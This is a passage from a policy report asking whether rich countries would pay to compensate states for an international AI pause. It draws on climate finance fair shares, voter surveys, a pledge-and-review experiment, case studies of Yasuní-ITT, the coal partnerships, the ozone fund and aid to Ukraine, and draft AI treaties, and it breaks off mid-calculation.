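*A fair share of climate finance?* (Pettinotti, Colenbrander and colleagues, 2025) divides the $100 billion among the 23 countries that the climate convention obliges to pay. Each country's portion is based on the average of its shares of the group's national income, population and carbon dioxide emissions since 1990. The paper compares this portion with the public climate finance the country provided in 2023, including its part of the finance from development banks and climate funds.

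The table gives their figures for ten of the countries, in billions of dollars.

| Country | Provided in 2023 | Fair share | Above or below share | Provided as % of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2.31 | 0.61 | +1.70 | 376% |
| France | 11.99 | 5.30 | +6.69 | 226% |
| Japan | 22.26 | 10.60 | +11.66 | 210% |
| Germany | 14.37 | 8.22 | +6.15 | 175% |
| United Kingdom | 6.06 | 5.85 | +0.21 | 104% |
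| Canada | 3.39 | 4.29 | −0.90 | 79% |
| Italy | 3.40 | 4.66 | −1.26 | 73% |
| Australia | 1.69 | 3.01 | −1.32 | 56% |
| Spain | 1.94 | 3.47 | −1.53 | 56% |
| United States | 18.41 | 44.73 | −26.32 | 41% |

Fifteen of the 23 countries provided at least their fair share. The other eight fell short by a total of $32.5 billion, and the United States accounted for $26.3 billion (81%) of that. The other 22 countries provided $79.8 billion, 44% more than their combined fair shares.

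That excess overstates donors' generosity because the figures count loans at face value. Japan, France and Germany together exceeded their shares by $24.5 billion, about 80% of the combined surplus of the 15 countries that met theirs. Japan and France give much of their climate finance as loans they expect to be repaid.

The American shortfall doesn't depend much on how the shares are calculated. The United States has just over a third of the 23 countries' population, so it would have fallen about $16 billion short even if population alone had set the shares. Pettinotti and colleagues left out private finance because nobody publishes it by country, and they note that the United States has a strong record of mobilising it. They therefore also tried dividing only $80 billion, assuming that private money covers the rest. This reduces the American gap to $17.4 billion, but that is 87% of the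 total shortfall.

The ranking has changed a lot in a few years. ODI, the think tank behind the series, found in an earlier edition that only Germany, Norway and Sweden were paying their fair share. The United States was paying less than 20% of its share, and less in dollars than France, Germany, Japan or Britain. By 2023, under President Biden, it had become the second-largest provider. An economy's size and past emissions change slowly, so most of that increase probably came from the change of government.

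ODI proposed these shares, and no donor has agreed to them. They also measure commitments rather than money paid out. A 2022 study by Cichocka and Mitchell, cited by Pettinotti and colleagues, found that donors disburse a smaller part of their climate commitments than of their other official finance.

### What predicts a donor's climate aid

Klöck, Molenaers and Weiler (2018), in *Responsibility, capacity, greenness or vulnerability?*, studied the bilateral climate aid of 30 donors from 2011 to 2015 to find out why some fall short. They divided each donor's aid by its population and counted projects with climate as a secondary aim at half their value. Their regressions estimate how aid varies with one donor characteristic when the others stay the same, and allow for differences in countries' usual levels of giving.

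Predicted climate aid rose steeply with wealth, from less than $3 per head a year in the poorest donor countries to well over $20 in the richest. It fell as total emissions rose, from about $12 per head for the countries with the smallest emissions to close to zero for those with the largest, although the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" would suggest the opposite. Both results were significant at the 1% level. Aid was also lower where emissions per head were high, at $7 for countries such as the United States and Australia compared with $13 for the cleanest donors, but the evidence for this was weaker.

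The result for total emissions doesn't fit a simple account of free riding. Total emissions partly measure a country's size, and a large country should have more reason to pay than a small one because it captures more of the benefit of its own payments. But the United States was by far the largest emitter in the sample, so a low American contribution alone could produce much of the effect.

Norway could have a similar influence on the result for wealth. It gave $165 per head a year, almost four times as much as Germany or Japan. Klöck and colleagues also mention an earlier study of mitigation aid, by Halimanjaya and Papyrakis, that found no effect of income or emissions per head. The link between wealth and climate aid is plausible but less certain than the significance level suggests.

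Public concern for the environment did not predict higher aid, though Klöck and colleagues accept that their two measures of it are rough. Donors with more Green members of parliament gave slightly less, perhaps because Green parties are often in opposition, and the share of adults with higher education made no difference. Donors more exposed to climate change did not consistently give more or less.

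General aid was a better predictor of climate finance. Donors that gave more development aid also gave more for climate, as did donors with more effective governments. The fair-share figures fit this pattern. Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden provided $20.8 billion of climate finance in 2023, compared with combined fair shares of $11.6 billion, and Pettinotti and colleagues found that all five met the 0.7% aid target on top of those shares.

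A pause fund would therefore probably get its first contributions from countries with large aid budgets, whether or not they were much involved in frontier AI. The regressions cannot show that wealth or aid habits cause donors to pay, and they cover five years in which no donor faced a deadline for the $100 billion goal.

### What voters say they support

Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi (2014) found that people in Germany and the United States were more supportive of paying for climate action in low-income countries when other countries shared the cost, according to Fabre's *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (2025). The study used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters.

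More recent surveys have found majorities in favor of large transfers. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. Among respondents who were not indifferent, 60% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported high-income countries paying $100 billion a year to help low-income countries adapt to climate change.

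Fabre and colleagues also tested a more costly policy, a worldwide cap on emissions. Polluters would buy permits, and every adult in the world would receive an equal share of the revenue. Even when told that the average person in their country would lose money, 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported it.

The researchers then tested whether people's stated support was sincere. In one test, people said only how many policies on a list they supported, so nobody had to reveal an unpopular opinion. Support estimated this way was less than three percentage points lower than when people were asked directly, a difference small enough to be chance. In another test, the researchers asked people to sign a petition and told them the results would be sent to the head of state's office. Support fell by seven points in Europe, to 69%, and did not change significantly in the United States. But when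 Americans first read a list of arguments for and against the policy, their support dropped by 11 points.

Fabre later surveyed 12,001 people in 11 high-income countries about the climate promises themselves. Among people who were not indifferent, 68% accepted the $300 billion target and 75% accepted paying into a loss and damage fund. In the United States, the figures were 61% and 70%.

Fabre also asked how large the target should be if it counted only grants or their equivalent. The median answer was $100 billion a year, about four times what donors now give in grants. This may not show that voters want far more grant funding, because Fabre had told people about the existing target and presented $100 billion in grants as a way of meeting it. The order of the options also affected the answers, so people probably had no firm sum in mind.

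Support for aid has also continued after the recent cuts. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) reports a survey of nine OECD countries from January and February 2026, just after the largest yearly fall in aid on record. In the survey, 73.5% of people supported rich countries giving 0.5% of their GDP as aid to the governments of poor ones.

### Why support has not become budgets

Voters' priorities are the most convincing explanation. Fabre began the survey with open questions, before people could guess its subject. Around 31% of those who described their concerns or wishes mentioned money or the cost of living, while hardly anyone mentioned global inequality. When people then divided the revenue from a wealth tax among five uses, they gave the smallest share, 17.5%, to health, education and renewable energy in low-income countries, although only 13% gave nothing to this use.

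A government that cuts aid takes little electoral risk. In Fabre's conjoint experiment, adding a cut in development aid to a political programme made people four percentage points less likely to choose it, while the average policy changed that likelihood by six points. The programmes did not have to balance their budgets, so respondents could keep the aid without giving up other spending. A finance minister might have to make that trade-off, so the real loss of support from cutting aid is probably smaller than four points.

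Support also depends on who pays. A minimum tax on billionaires was the most popular of the global policies Fabre tested, with 81% acceptance. Only 41% of respondents agreed that their own taxes should go towards solving global problems, and 28% disagreed.

Fabre and colleagues suggest that politicians may not know how much support exists. The median person in their survey underestimated their compatriots' support for the emissions policy by 16 percentage points, which is some indirect evidence for this. But the survey was of the public, and politicians have better polling. Fabre also points out that people underestimate support for national climate policies and wealth taxes, and politicians debate those anyway.

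Fabre and colleagues offer several other explanations that they did not test. National media and elections may encourage people to think about policy in national terms. Politicians may consider global transfers impractical, or expect key countries to refuse. Wealthy people, who would lose the most from redistribution, may have too much influence over public debate.

These surveys probably overstate support for a pause fund. In the 2023 surveys, about 62% of people wanted more foreign aid, but only 17% wanted it unconditionally. Among those who set conditions, 73% wanted to be sure the money would reach people in need, a condition that compensation for idle data centres would not meet. When Fabre asked why rich countries should help poor ones, 54% chose moral duty and 38% chose the rich countries' long-term interest. Supporters of a pause fund would have to rely mostly on self-interest, the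 less popular reason.

### Whether reviewing pledges raises payments

Donors might pay more if others examined and publicly judged their pledges. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this with 195 students at a German university, in groups of five.

Each student had five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip a student contributed paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, everyone lost €20. Beyond 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily to zero at 100 chips. The black chips alone could not prevent the loss, because a group had only 25 of them.

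The students' incentives resemble those of the five donors. Each chip past 50 lowered the chance of losing €20 by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player on average. Including the €0.05 payment, a student who gave up a €1 chip got back €0.45, while the group gained €2.25 in total.

The students proposed group targets, and the median proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual sums and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding, but everyone could see what everyone else had done. In three of the four versions of the game, the students also graded one another after the pledges, between the two contribution stages or at the end.

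In every version, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of pledges. Grading at the beginning or end raised the proposed targets by about 13 chips, and pledges were higher in all three graded versions. Contributions rose noticeably only when students expected grades at the end, to 19% above the level without grades. This cut the average chance of the loss from 84% to 62%. Even this increase in contributions narrowly missed the usual threshold for weak statistical significance (p = 0.112).

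Much of the extra ambition in a higher group target was lost before students contributed. When the target was ten chips higher, each student pledged about two more chips, but each extra chip pledged went with only about 0.3 more contributed. Students' expectations mattered more, as each extra chip a student expected from the others went with almost 0.8 more contributed.

When grading took place at the end, students who had pledged more also received worse grades than those who had pledged less but contributed the same amount. If donors expected the same treatment, they could protect their reputations by pledging less.

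In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, a few free riders, defined as people who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, did a lot of damage. The six groups that were certain to lose the €20 averaged 1.66 free riders, compared with 0.09 in the 11 most successful groups. The other members responded to the free riders by giving less in the second stage.

Real donors seem more tolerant of others' shortfalls than the students were. The United States gave far less than its fair share for years, while Japan and France gave more than double theirs. Governments deal with each other repeatedly and have other reasons to give, such as winning contracts for their companies or influence abroad. The students played once for real money, had equal endowments and knew exactly what everyone had contributed. Donors still disagree about how to count a loan, so a review of their payments would probably work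 less well than it did in the laboratory.

Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that reviews harmed cooperation, and recommended combining them with other measures, such as trade arrangements. In a separate experiment described by the Frankfurt School, a German business school, transfers from richer to poorer players made groups more likely to meet a shared climate goal. This suggests that the money is useful once provided, but it does not make donors more likely to provide it.

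### Free riding or domestic politics

Free riding between countries and politics within them could both explain low payments. If voters mainly feared that other countries would free ride, they should turn against a policy when fewer countries take part. Fabre tested this by varying which countries would take part. Acceptance of a wealth tax that partly funds low-income countries fell from 74% when all other countries joined to 68% when only some did. Acceptance of an international version of the emissions policy fell from 68% to 65% when the members' share of world emissions dropped by about half.

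These are small effects. Fabre cites Aklin and Mildenberger, who argued in 2020 that the evidence for free riding on climate policy is not compelling, and that conflicts within countries over who bears the cost explain inaction equally well. American payments also changed greatly from one president to the next while the incentive to free ride stayed much the same, which points to domestic politics.

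Domestic politics seems to explain more of the differences between donors, and of the changes in what each one pays, than free riding does, but free riding still matters. Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi found that sharing the cost raised support, and 48% of those who wanted more aid on certain conditions said that other rich countries must give more too. Governments may also care more than voters do about what their rivals pay, especially in an AI pause, where the main donors could be competitors.

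A pause fund would need to deal with both problems. Klöck and colleagues cite work by Pickering, Jotzo and Wood suggesting that clear criteria for dividing the cost would raise more climate finance. But assigned shares would do little to restrain a new government that did not want to pay. The United States had made specific national pledges to the Green Climate Fund and still cancelled $4 billion of them. Payment in advance would be safer, but voters would have to accept the whole cost before the pause had brought them any benefit.

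## Case studies of other international payments

Ecuador asked the world for $3.6 billion to leave oil in the ground and received about $13 million. Ukraine has received $193 billion in budget support since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, as well as many weapons. Rich countries also offered South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam money to move away from coal, and they pay into a fund that helps developing countries comply with the ozone treaty. These four cases give some idea of whether the climate finance goals are typical of international payments.

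### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

The Yasuní-ITT initiative is the closest precedent for paying a state for income it gives up, as a pause fund would. In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under a national park in the Amazon if other countries paid half of what the oil was worth. The oil was in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields. The United Nations Development Programme, which helped set up the trust fund for the money, valued it at $7.2 billion at 2007 prices (UNDP 2013).

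According to a document published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, the $3.6 billion Ecuador requested was half of the revenue the state would lose. It cannot be half the market price of the oil, as PBS (2013) describes it, because the full price would then be $7.2 billion, or about $8.50 a barrel, and crude sold for around $70 a barrel in 2007. The lost revenue could plausibly be that far below the market price, since Ecuador would have had to pay for extraction and wait years for the income. The request stayed at $3.6 billion even though oil had reached roughly $100 a barrel by 2013, so the deal became worse for Ecuador.

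Correa's government estimated that leaving the oil in the ground would avoid 400 million tons of carbon dioxide, according to *Ecuador dumps Amazon nature for oil scheme* (2013). On that estimate, donors would pay only $9 a ton, although the true cost would be higher if other producers pumped more oil to replace it.

The trust fund opened in August 2010, three years after the offer, and held only $6.5 million at the end of 2012, according to Michigan Public (2013). The following April, Ecuador Times' *Yasuni initiative raised about $336,77 million* (2013) put the total raised at around 10% of the target. By the time Correa abandoned the plan in August 2013, Ecuador had received $13.3 million, or 0.37% of the target. Amazon Watch, a campaign group, counted another $116 million in pledges. The April total was 25 times the cash received, so it presumably included some very loose promises.

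If the sum Ecuador sought is treated as the need, the promise-to-need ratio was about 0.04, because donors paid or pledged only $129 million. The delivery ratio was about 0.10, though some of the pledges may not have been due yet. The $100 billion climate goal had a much higher promise-to-need ratio of 0.25 to 1.

Correa blamed the rest of the world and said that Ecuador had asked for shared responsibility, not charity. Mongabay's *Ecuador shelves big idea for saving the Amazon* (2013) reports that most of the money came from private donors and the UN, and describes the failure to attract governments as decisive. Amazon Watch cites polls in which 90% of Ecuadorians wanted to leave the oil untouched, so lack of support at home does not explain the plan's failure.

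The design of the offer probably put governments off. Michigan Public observed that the appeal could sound like blackmail, because Ecuador was asking for money not to damage its own forest. A donor also had to trust every future Ecuadorian government to leave the oil alone, long after the money had been spent. If the plan had worked, other oil producers could have asked for the same terms. Nobody has shown how much these concerns influenced governments, but all three would apply to almost any payment for restraint.

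### Coal deals with South Africa, Indonesia and Vietnam

Under a Just Energy Transition Partnership, a group of rich countries offers a coal-dependent country a package of finance to help it switch to cleaner energy. ESG Dive gives the original offers as $8.5 billion for South Africa in 2021, and $20 billion for Indonesia and $15.5 billion for Vietnam in 2022, for a total of $44 billion.

South Africa's total later grew, but sources disagree about its size. Free Malaysia Today's *US pulls out of coal phase-out initiative for major polluters* (2025) gives $11.6 billion, while the Los Angeles Times' *The US has withdrawn from a climate agreement that helps developing nations* (2025) reports South Africa's own figure of $13.8 billion. The higher figure may include donors outside the original group.

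The packages mix grants, concessional loans, commercial loans and private investment. The United States promised South Africa $1.063 billion, but only $56 million (5%) of that was grants, according to DW. The other $1 billion was potential commercial investment. It offered Indonesia and Vietnam more than $3 billion, mostly as commercial loans.

The United States withdrew in March 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. By then it had disbursed only a fraction of the roughly $4 billion it had pledged to the three countries, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Realizing the Potential of Just Energy Transition Partnerships*.

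The three countries lost help worth less than $4 billion, because most of the American pledge was commercial loans, which have a grant equivalent close to zero. The grants were the hardest part to replace, and ESG Dive reports that the withdrawal cancelled grant-funded projects already in planning or under way.

Other donors stayed, and Germany replaced the United States as co-leader of Indonesia's partnership, alongside Japan. The Center on Global Energy Policy judged in 2025 that the partnerships' problems were serious but not fatal. DW reported that Indonesia's headline total, by then $21.6 billion, had not changed after the US departure. Other donors may have made up the difference, but the unchanged total may also mean that the headline figure is a poor guide to how much money donors have budgeted.

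Results have been disappointing so far. *The broken promise of coal transition finance* (Daley and Lawrie, 2026), an opinion article, reports that Indonesia's partnership had not closed a single coal plant by June 2026, more than three years after it began. Plant closures do not measure how much money has arrived, because donors could have paid for power lines or solar farms first, but closing coal plants was a central aim.

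International Rivers' *New report* (2026) found that the $15.5 billion pledged to Vietnam covers about 11% of what the country needs, which implies a need of roughly $140 billion. International Rivers campaigns on these issues and may overstate the need, but even if the true need were half as large, the pledge would cover only about 22% of it.

The use of loans probably explains part of the slow progress. A solar farm can repay a loan by selling electricity, but a coal plant that closes early stops earning while its owner still has debts and workers to pay. Loans therefore suit building clean power much better than closing coal plants.

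### The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, requires countries to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Multilateral Fund pays for developing countries to comply. Unlike the climate finance goals, the protocol gives each developed country an assessed share to pay, has its parties agree which costs the fund will cover, and restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

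Assessed shares are based on the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget. In a $1 billion funding round, a country with a 10% share would owe $100 million. It could still pay late, but everyone would know how much it owed.

The fund covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. Suppose a refrigerator factory has to replace a production line, and a line that uses a safe chemical costs $5 million, while one that uses a banned chemical costs $3 million. The incremental cost is $2 million. The fund does not pay the other $3 million because the factory would have needed a new line anyway.

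The parties also estimate how much funding is needed before they negotiate the amount. A technical panel assessed the funding required for 2027–2029, and the parties discussed its assessment in July 2026, ahead of negotiations scheduled for November, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026). The $100 billion climate goal, by contrast, began as Gordon Brown's "working figure".

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is small compared with the $100 billion annual climate goal. Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* reports that in October 2023 the parties agreed on $1 billion for the three years from 2024. That is about $333 million a year, or 0.3% of the climate goal. Split evenly among the 147 developing countries the treaty covers, it would give each about $2.3 million a year.

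Evidence on how reliably donors pay is indirect. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) complained that the fund still had "plenty of budget left" and was spending too little of it. A budget can include money not yet received, so this does not prove that every donor had paid. But it suggests that a shortage of money was not the fund's main problem, whereas it is for the loss and damage fund.

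The results are also good. The Environmental Investigation Agency, which has no obvious reason to favor the fund, found that developing countries were ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, ozone-depleting chemicals used in refrigeration. The fund ties grants to compliance and recently set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve atmospheric monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define 98th meeting Executive Committee*. Monitoring stations can detect emissions that a country has not reported.

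It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the rules. The trade restrictions give countries a strong reason to join the treaty, but they apply to non-members, so a member that pays late does not face them. Damage to the ozone layer also harms people in donor countries, and manufacturers could make substitutes for the banned chemicals. Most importantly, the bill was low. The $300 billion climate target would require 900 times as much each year, and donors might resist assessed shares of a sum that large.

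### Aid to Ukraine

Ukraine received $31.1 billion in budget support within about ten months of the invasion, while climate finance donors took thirteen years to reach their yearly goal. The table uses figures from Ukraine's Ministry of Finance (2026), in billions of dollars, and covers only money for the state budget, so it leaves out most military aid.

| Year | Ordinary loans | Loans backed by Russian assets | Grants | Total |
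|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from February) | 16.9 | – | 14.2 | 31.1 |
| 2023 | 30.9 | – | 11.6 | 42.5 |
| 2024 | 29.1 | 1.0 | 11.6 | 41.7 |
| 2025 | 13.8 | 37.9 | 0.7 | 52.4 |
| 2026 (to 28 July) | 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.6 | 25.3 |
| Total | 97.6 | 48.7 | 46.7 | 192.9 |

Loans made up 76% of the total and grants 24%. The true share of grants may be closer to 20%, because the $8.4 billion that the ministry lists as EU grants in 2026 could include money from a new EU loan.

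Some of these loans are much more generous than others. Ukraine has to repay the ordinary ones, most of which carry low interest rates. OSW's *Relative stabilisation* (2026) reports that Ukraine's public debt rose from $98 billion in early 2022 to $213 billion in early 2026. The second group of loans costs Ukraine little because income from frozen Russian assets repays them. The EU's new €90 billion loan is to be repaid from Russian war reparations, according to the Council of the EU's *EU financial assistance to Ukraine*. If Russia never pays, that loan will in effect be a grant.

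*EU Assistance to Ukraine (in U.S. Dollars)*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts total EU support at over $226 billion by June 2026, with 65% of it in grants or in kind. The total covers other kinds of aid too, including weapons, which countries mostly give away.

*Ukraine Support After Three Years of War* (Bomprezzi, Cherepinskiy and colleagues) counted €267 billion in military, financial and humanitarian aid from all donors by the end of 2024, including aid earmarked but not yet delivered. The total had passed €309 billion by June 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and at that pace would have reached roughly €350 billion by the end of the year.

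These sums are large, but not far larger than climate finance. Aid to Ukraine ran at around €90 billion a year up to 2024, while the OECD counted $136.7 billion of climate finance in 2024. However, Oxfam estimated the grant equivalent of that year's climate finance at only $32.5–44.5 billion, and about half of the aid to Ukraine was military. Donors probably gave away more for Ukraine than for climate, and they certainly did it faster.

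#### Why donors paid

The European Commission regards aid to Ukraine as an investment in European security, according to PISM's *The question of long-term EU support to Ukraine*. Masters explains in *Here's How Much Aid the United States Has Sent Ukraine* that the Biden administration feared a Russian victory would encourage further aggression, including by China.

Differences between donors partly support this explanation. Estonia and Denmark allocated more than 2.5% of their 2021 GDP over three years, and Lithuania and Latvia around 2%. France, Italy and Spain, which are farther from Russia, gave only about 0.1% a year. But distance cannot fully explain the differences, because military aid from eastern Europe has been falling while Scandinavia, Germany and Britain have given more.

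Donors also had money to gain at home. Masters cites a finding that aid for Ukraine had paid for defence manufacturing in more than 70 American cities. A cash transfer to a foreign treasury would not have domestic manufacturers to support it.

Even with a war in Europe, the United States, Germany and Britain each spent less than 0.2% of GDP a year on aid to Ukraine. Bomprezzi and colleagues calculate that Germany's tax subsidy for diesel costs three times as much each year as its military aid to Ukraine. Germany also gave a larger share of its GDP to help free Kuwait in 1990–91 (0.6%) than it gave Ukraine in three years (0.4%).

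Donors' accounts can exaggerate security aid as well as climate finance. Germany's government reports €100 billion of bilateral aid to Ukraine, but the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* counts only €41.7 billion of that as bilateral aid. Germany spent another €35.9 billion at home, largely on refugees, and €22 billion is future military commitments.

#### How secure the money was

*Europe steps up* (Trebesch and Nishikawa, 2026) reports that American aid to Ukraine fell by 99% in 2025. Europe raised its financial and humanitarian aid by 59% and its military aid by 67% compared with the 2022–2024 average, which kept total aid close to the level of earlier years. However, Bruegel's *International support to Ukraine is insufficient and declining* (2026) reports that military aid was almost a third below its 2023 peak. These findings can both be right, because *Europe steps up* compares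 total aid with a three-year average, while Bruegel compares military aid with its highest year.

The United States gave Ukraine $30.2 billion of budget support before 2025, all of it in grants, and nothing in 2025 or the first seven months of 2026. Europe replaced the money, but mostly not as grants, so grants to Ukraine's budget fell from $11.6 billion in 2024 to $0.7 billion in 2025.

Money that Congress had already approved for the war in Ukraine proved more secure than presidential pledges of climate finance. Congress made $196 billion available for the war and related spending, and the United States had disbursed 62% of it by June 2026. Deliveries continued under Trump, apart from two temporary pauses in 2025, but his administration cancelled $4 billion of pledges to the Green Climate Fund. The comparison is imperfect because many of the weapons were already on order from American factories.

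European money was also slow at times. EU leaders approved the €90 billion loan in December 2025, but a Hungarian veto delayed it until April 2026. KSE Institute (2026) describes foreign funding as weak at the start of the year, with June as the turning point. In the first half of 2026, monthly financial and humanitarian aid was 41% below its 2025 average, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2026).

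Ukraine still faces a funding gap of about €70 billion for 2027. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission proposed providing up to €45 billion more (Sukhov, 2026, *European Commission approves proposal to provide additional $49.5 billion to Ukraine*). That would cover up to 64% of the gap, but member states have yet to approve the proposal.

### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Donors' main motive | Size | Obligation to pay | Penalty for not paying |
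|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasuní-ITT | Protecting the climate and a forest | $3.6 billion sought, $13.3 million received | None | None for donors, but Ecuador drills |
| Just Energy Transition Partnerships | Cutting emissions from coal | $44 billion originally offered, mostly not as grants | Voluntary pledges | None |
| Multilateral Fund | Protecting the ozone layer, including for their own people | About $1 billion for 2024–2026 | Assessed share for each developed country | Visible arrears; trade restrictions only for leaving the treaty |
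| Ukraine | Their own security | $192.9 billion in budget support by July 2026, plus weapons | National budget laws and EU decisions | A greater threat from Russia |

The $100 billion climate goal did better than the two voluntary environmental offers. By the OECD's count, donors reached 83% of it by the deadline, though mostly with loans. Weak promises and heavy use of loans therefore seem fairly normal when rich countries pay for something that benefits everyone.

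Donors paid more reliably when they had a direct interest in the result. Ukraine's donors had no treaty obligation to pay, and the Multilateral Fund has worked without a military threat, so neither a legal duty nor fear of a rival is always necessary. But these cases don't show that either one would be enough to make donors pay for something else.

These four cases can suggest causes but cannot prove them, because they differ in too many ways at once. Yasuní, for example, had a weak motive, no obligation, a late start and a doubtful guarantee, and any one of these might have made it fail. The cases are also well known partly because their results were striking. A fairer test would list every large international payment that governments had proposed, including those that attracted no attention, and compare how much each raised.

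Changes within a single case are more informative, because most other things stay the same. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine when American aid collapsed in 2025, but the new president judged America's interest in the war differently. A security motive can therefore raise money quickly, but the money may not last beyond the next election.

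## What has been proposed and pledged on AI

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the compensation an AI pause would require, and no government seems to have pledged money for it. The clearest offer in the draft agreements is access to permitted AI. The money announced so far for AI in poorer countries is meant to build their capacity, not to compensate anyone for limiting AI development.

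### What the draft agreements offer

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty of fifteen articles. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models.

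The main incentive to join is the trade rules. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to outsiders. They could also stop outsiders from renting chips remotely or using AI models over the internet. A country that imports its chips would therefore lose a great deal by staying out. A country that can buy chips freely today would be joining to avoid that loss and would gain nothing new, although Scher and colleagues call this a positive incentive.

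The offer is weaker for a state that wants its own chip industry. Members could buy chip-making equipment only if every member of the Executive Council agreed, and the council would initially consist of the United States and China.

The draft specifies who would pay only for the coalition's regular budget. Executive Council members would fund it through assessed contributions, so the United States and China would share the cost at first. This differs from the UN climate convention, under which China has no duty to pay, and is closer to the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. But the two countries would set the budget and their own shares by consensus, so either could block an increase. None of the draft's fifteen articles creates a fund for states that lose from the pause.

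Scher and colleagues do mention payments to people and companies. They note that the Constitution would require the US government to compensate the owners of any chips it seized. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work, as a precedent for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs. They estimate that the top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year. Lost salaries are also much easier to check than lost economic growth.

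The rules on leaving also matter for compensation. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If donors stopped paying, a state could leave in protest only by giving up those clusters. Donors would have little to fear from missing a payment, so recipients would have good reason to want the money in advance.

Finke expects countries to comply mainly to protect their reputations. In the scenario he considers, the NATO countries and China sign an agreement, and few material penalties bind the great powers. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. With a fixed period, donors could at least budget for that time. Under the MIRI draft, which has no end date and a review every three years, they could not know the total cost.

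Finke also suggests a notice period of only four months, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. If a fund paid a year's compensation in advance, a state could collect the money, give notice the next day and leave four months later with eight months' unearned compensation. Smaller, more frequent payments would reduce this risk.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out the conditional pause that the Existential Risk Observatory prefers, and treats incentives as one of five processes that bear on such agreements. A fund for this kind of pause would work like insurance, because donors would have to commit money against a loss that might never happen. A finance minister looking for savings could be tempted to cut that money.

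The reviewed proposals also cap training at between 10^21 and 10^25 operations. A cap at the low end would stop many more developers, and so give more states a reason to ask for compensation.

### Sharing the gains from AI

Researchers have given more attention to sharing the gains from AI than to compensating states that give them up. In GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and Manning list several ways to share the money. Companies could give away profits above a certain level, governments could spend some of the proceeds of AI-driven growth on aid, or a fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. They find that supporters of such schemes have both geopolitical and developmental motives. *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers using shared benefits to persuade states to join a coalition on safe AI development,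 which is close to the purpose of a pause fund.

This money depends on AI companies' profits, which a pause could reduce. Suppose a company promises to give away half of its profits above $10 billion a year. Without a pause, it would make $30 billion and give $10 billion. If the pause holds its profits to $12 billion, it gives $1 billion, and the fund loses 90% of its income just as states begin to claim compensation. Profits might rise at first, since companies would stop paying for large training runs while their existing models kept bringing in revenue. But nobody could safely promise states fixed payments from such an uncertain income.

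These schemes are also mostly ideas so far. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) conclude in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that AI governance lacks systematic ways to share benefits.

### The UN's proposed fund

In 2024, an advisory body to the UN secretary-general recommended a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) explains how this Global Fund for AI could work. It would start with $1–3 billion and run for two to four years, so it would spend between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year. Governments and charitable foundations would contribute voluntarily.

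The United Nations sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have unreliable electricity, little computing power and few experts, while those in tier 4 develop their own foundation models. The fund would concentrate on tier 0, where returns are too low to attract private investors. It would pay for a basic level of skills, computing, data and models, and for a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

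A pause fund would have a different purpose and mostly different recipients. Tier 4 countries would have the largest claims, and they would be paid for not training models. The two funds could coexist, because a poor country could use its grant to run existing models during a pause. But under the MIRI draft, a national computing centre with more than 16 H100s would need international monitoring.

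Some of the UN's fundraising ideas could be useful to a pause fund, such as having large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. The UN points to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health organisation Unitaid since 2006, but that is only about $130 million a year. The platforms could also stop donating at any time.

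Bonds look more promising. Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, gets some of its money through a scheme in which donors make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells bonds backed by these pledges so that Gavi receives the cash immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the investors. According to the United Nations, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the scheme's first five years.

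Suppose donors to a pause fund bound themselves to pay $1 billion a year for ten years, and investors wanted a return of 4%. The fund could raise about

$1 billion × [1 − 1.04^−10] ÷ 0.04 = $8.1 billion

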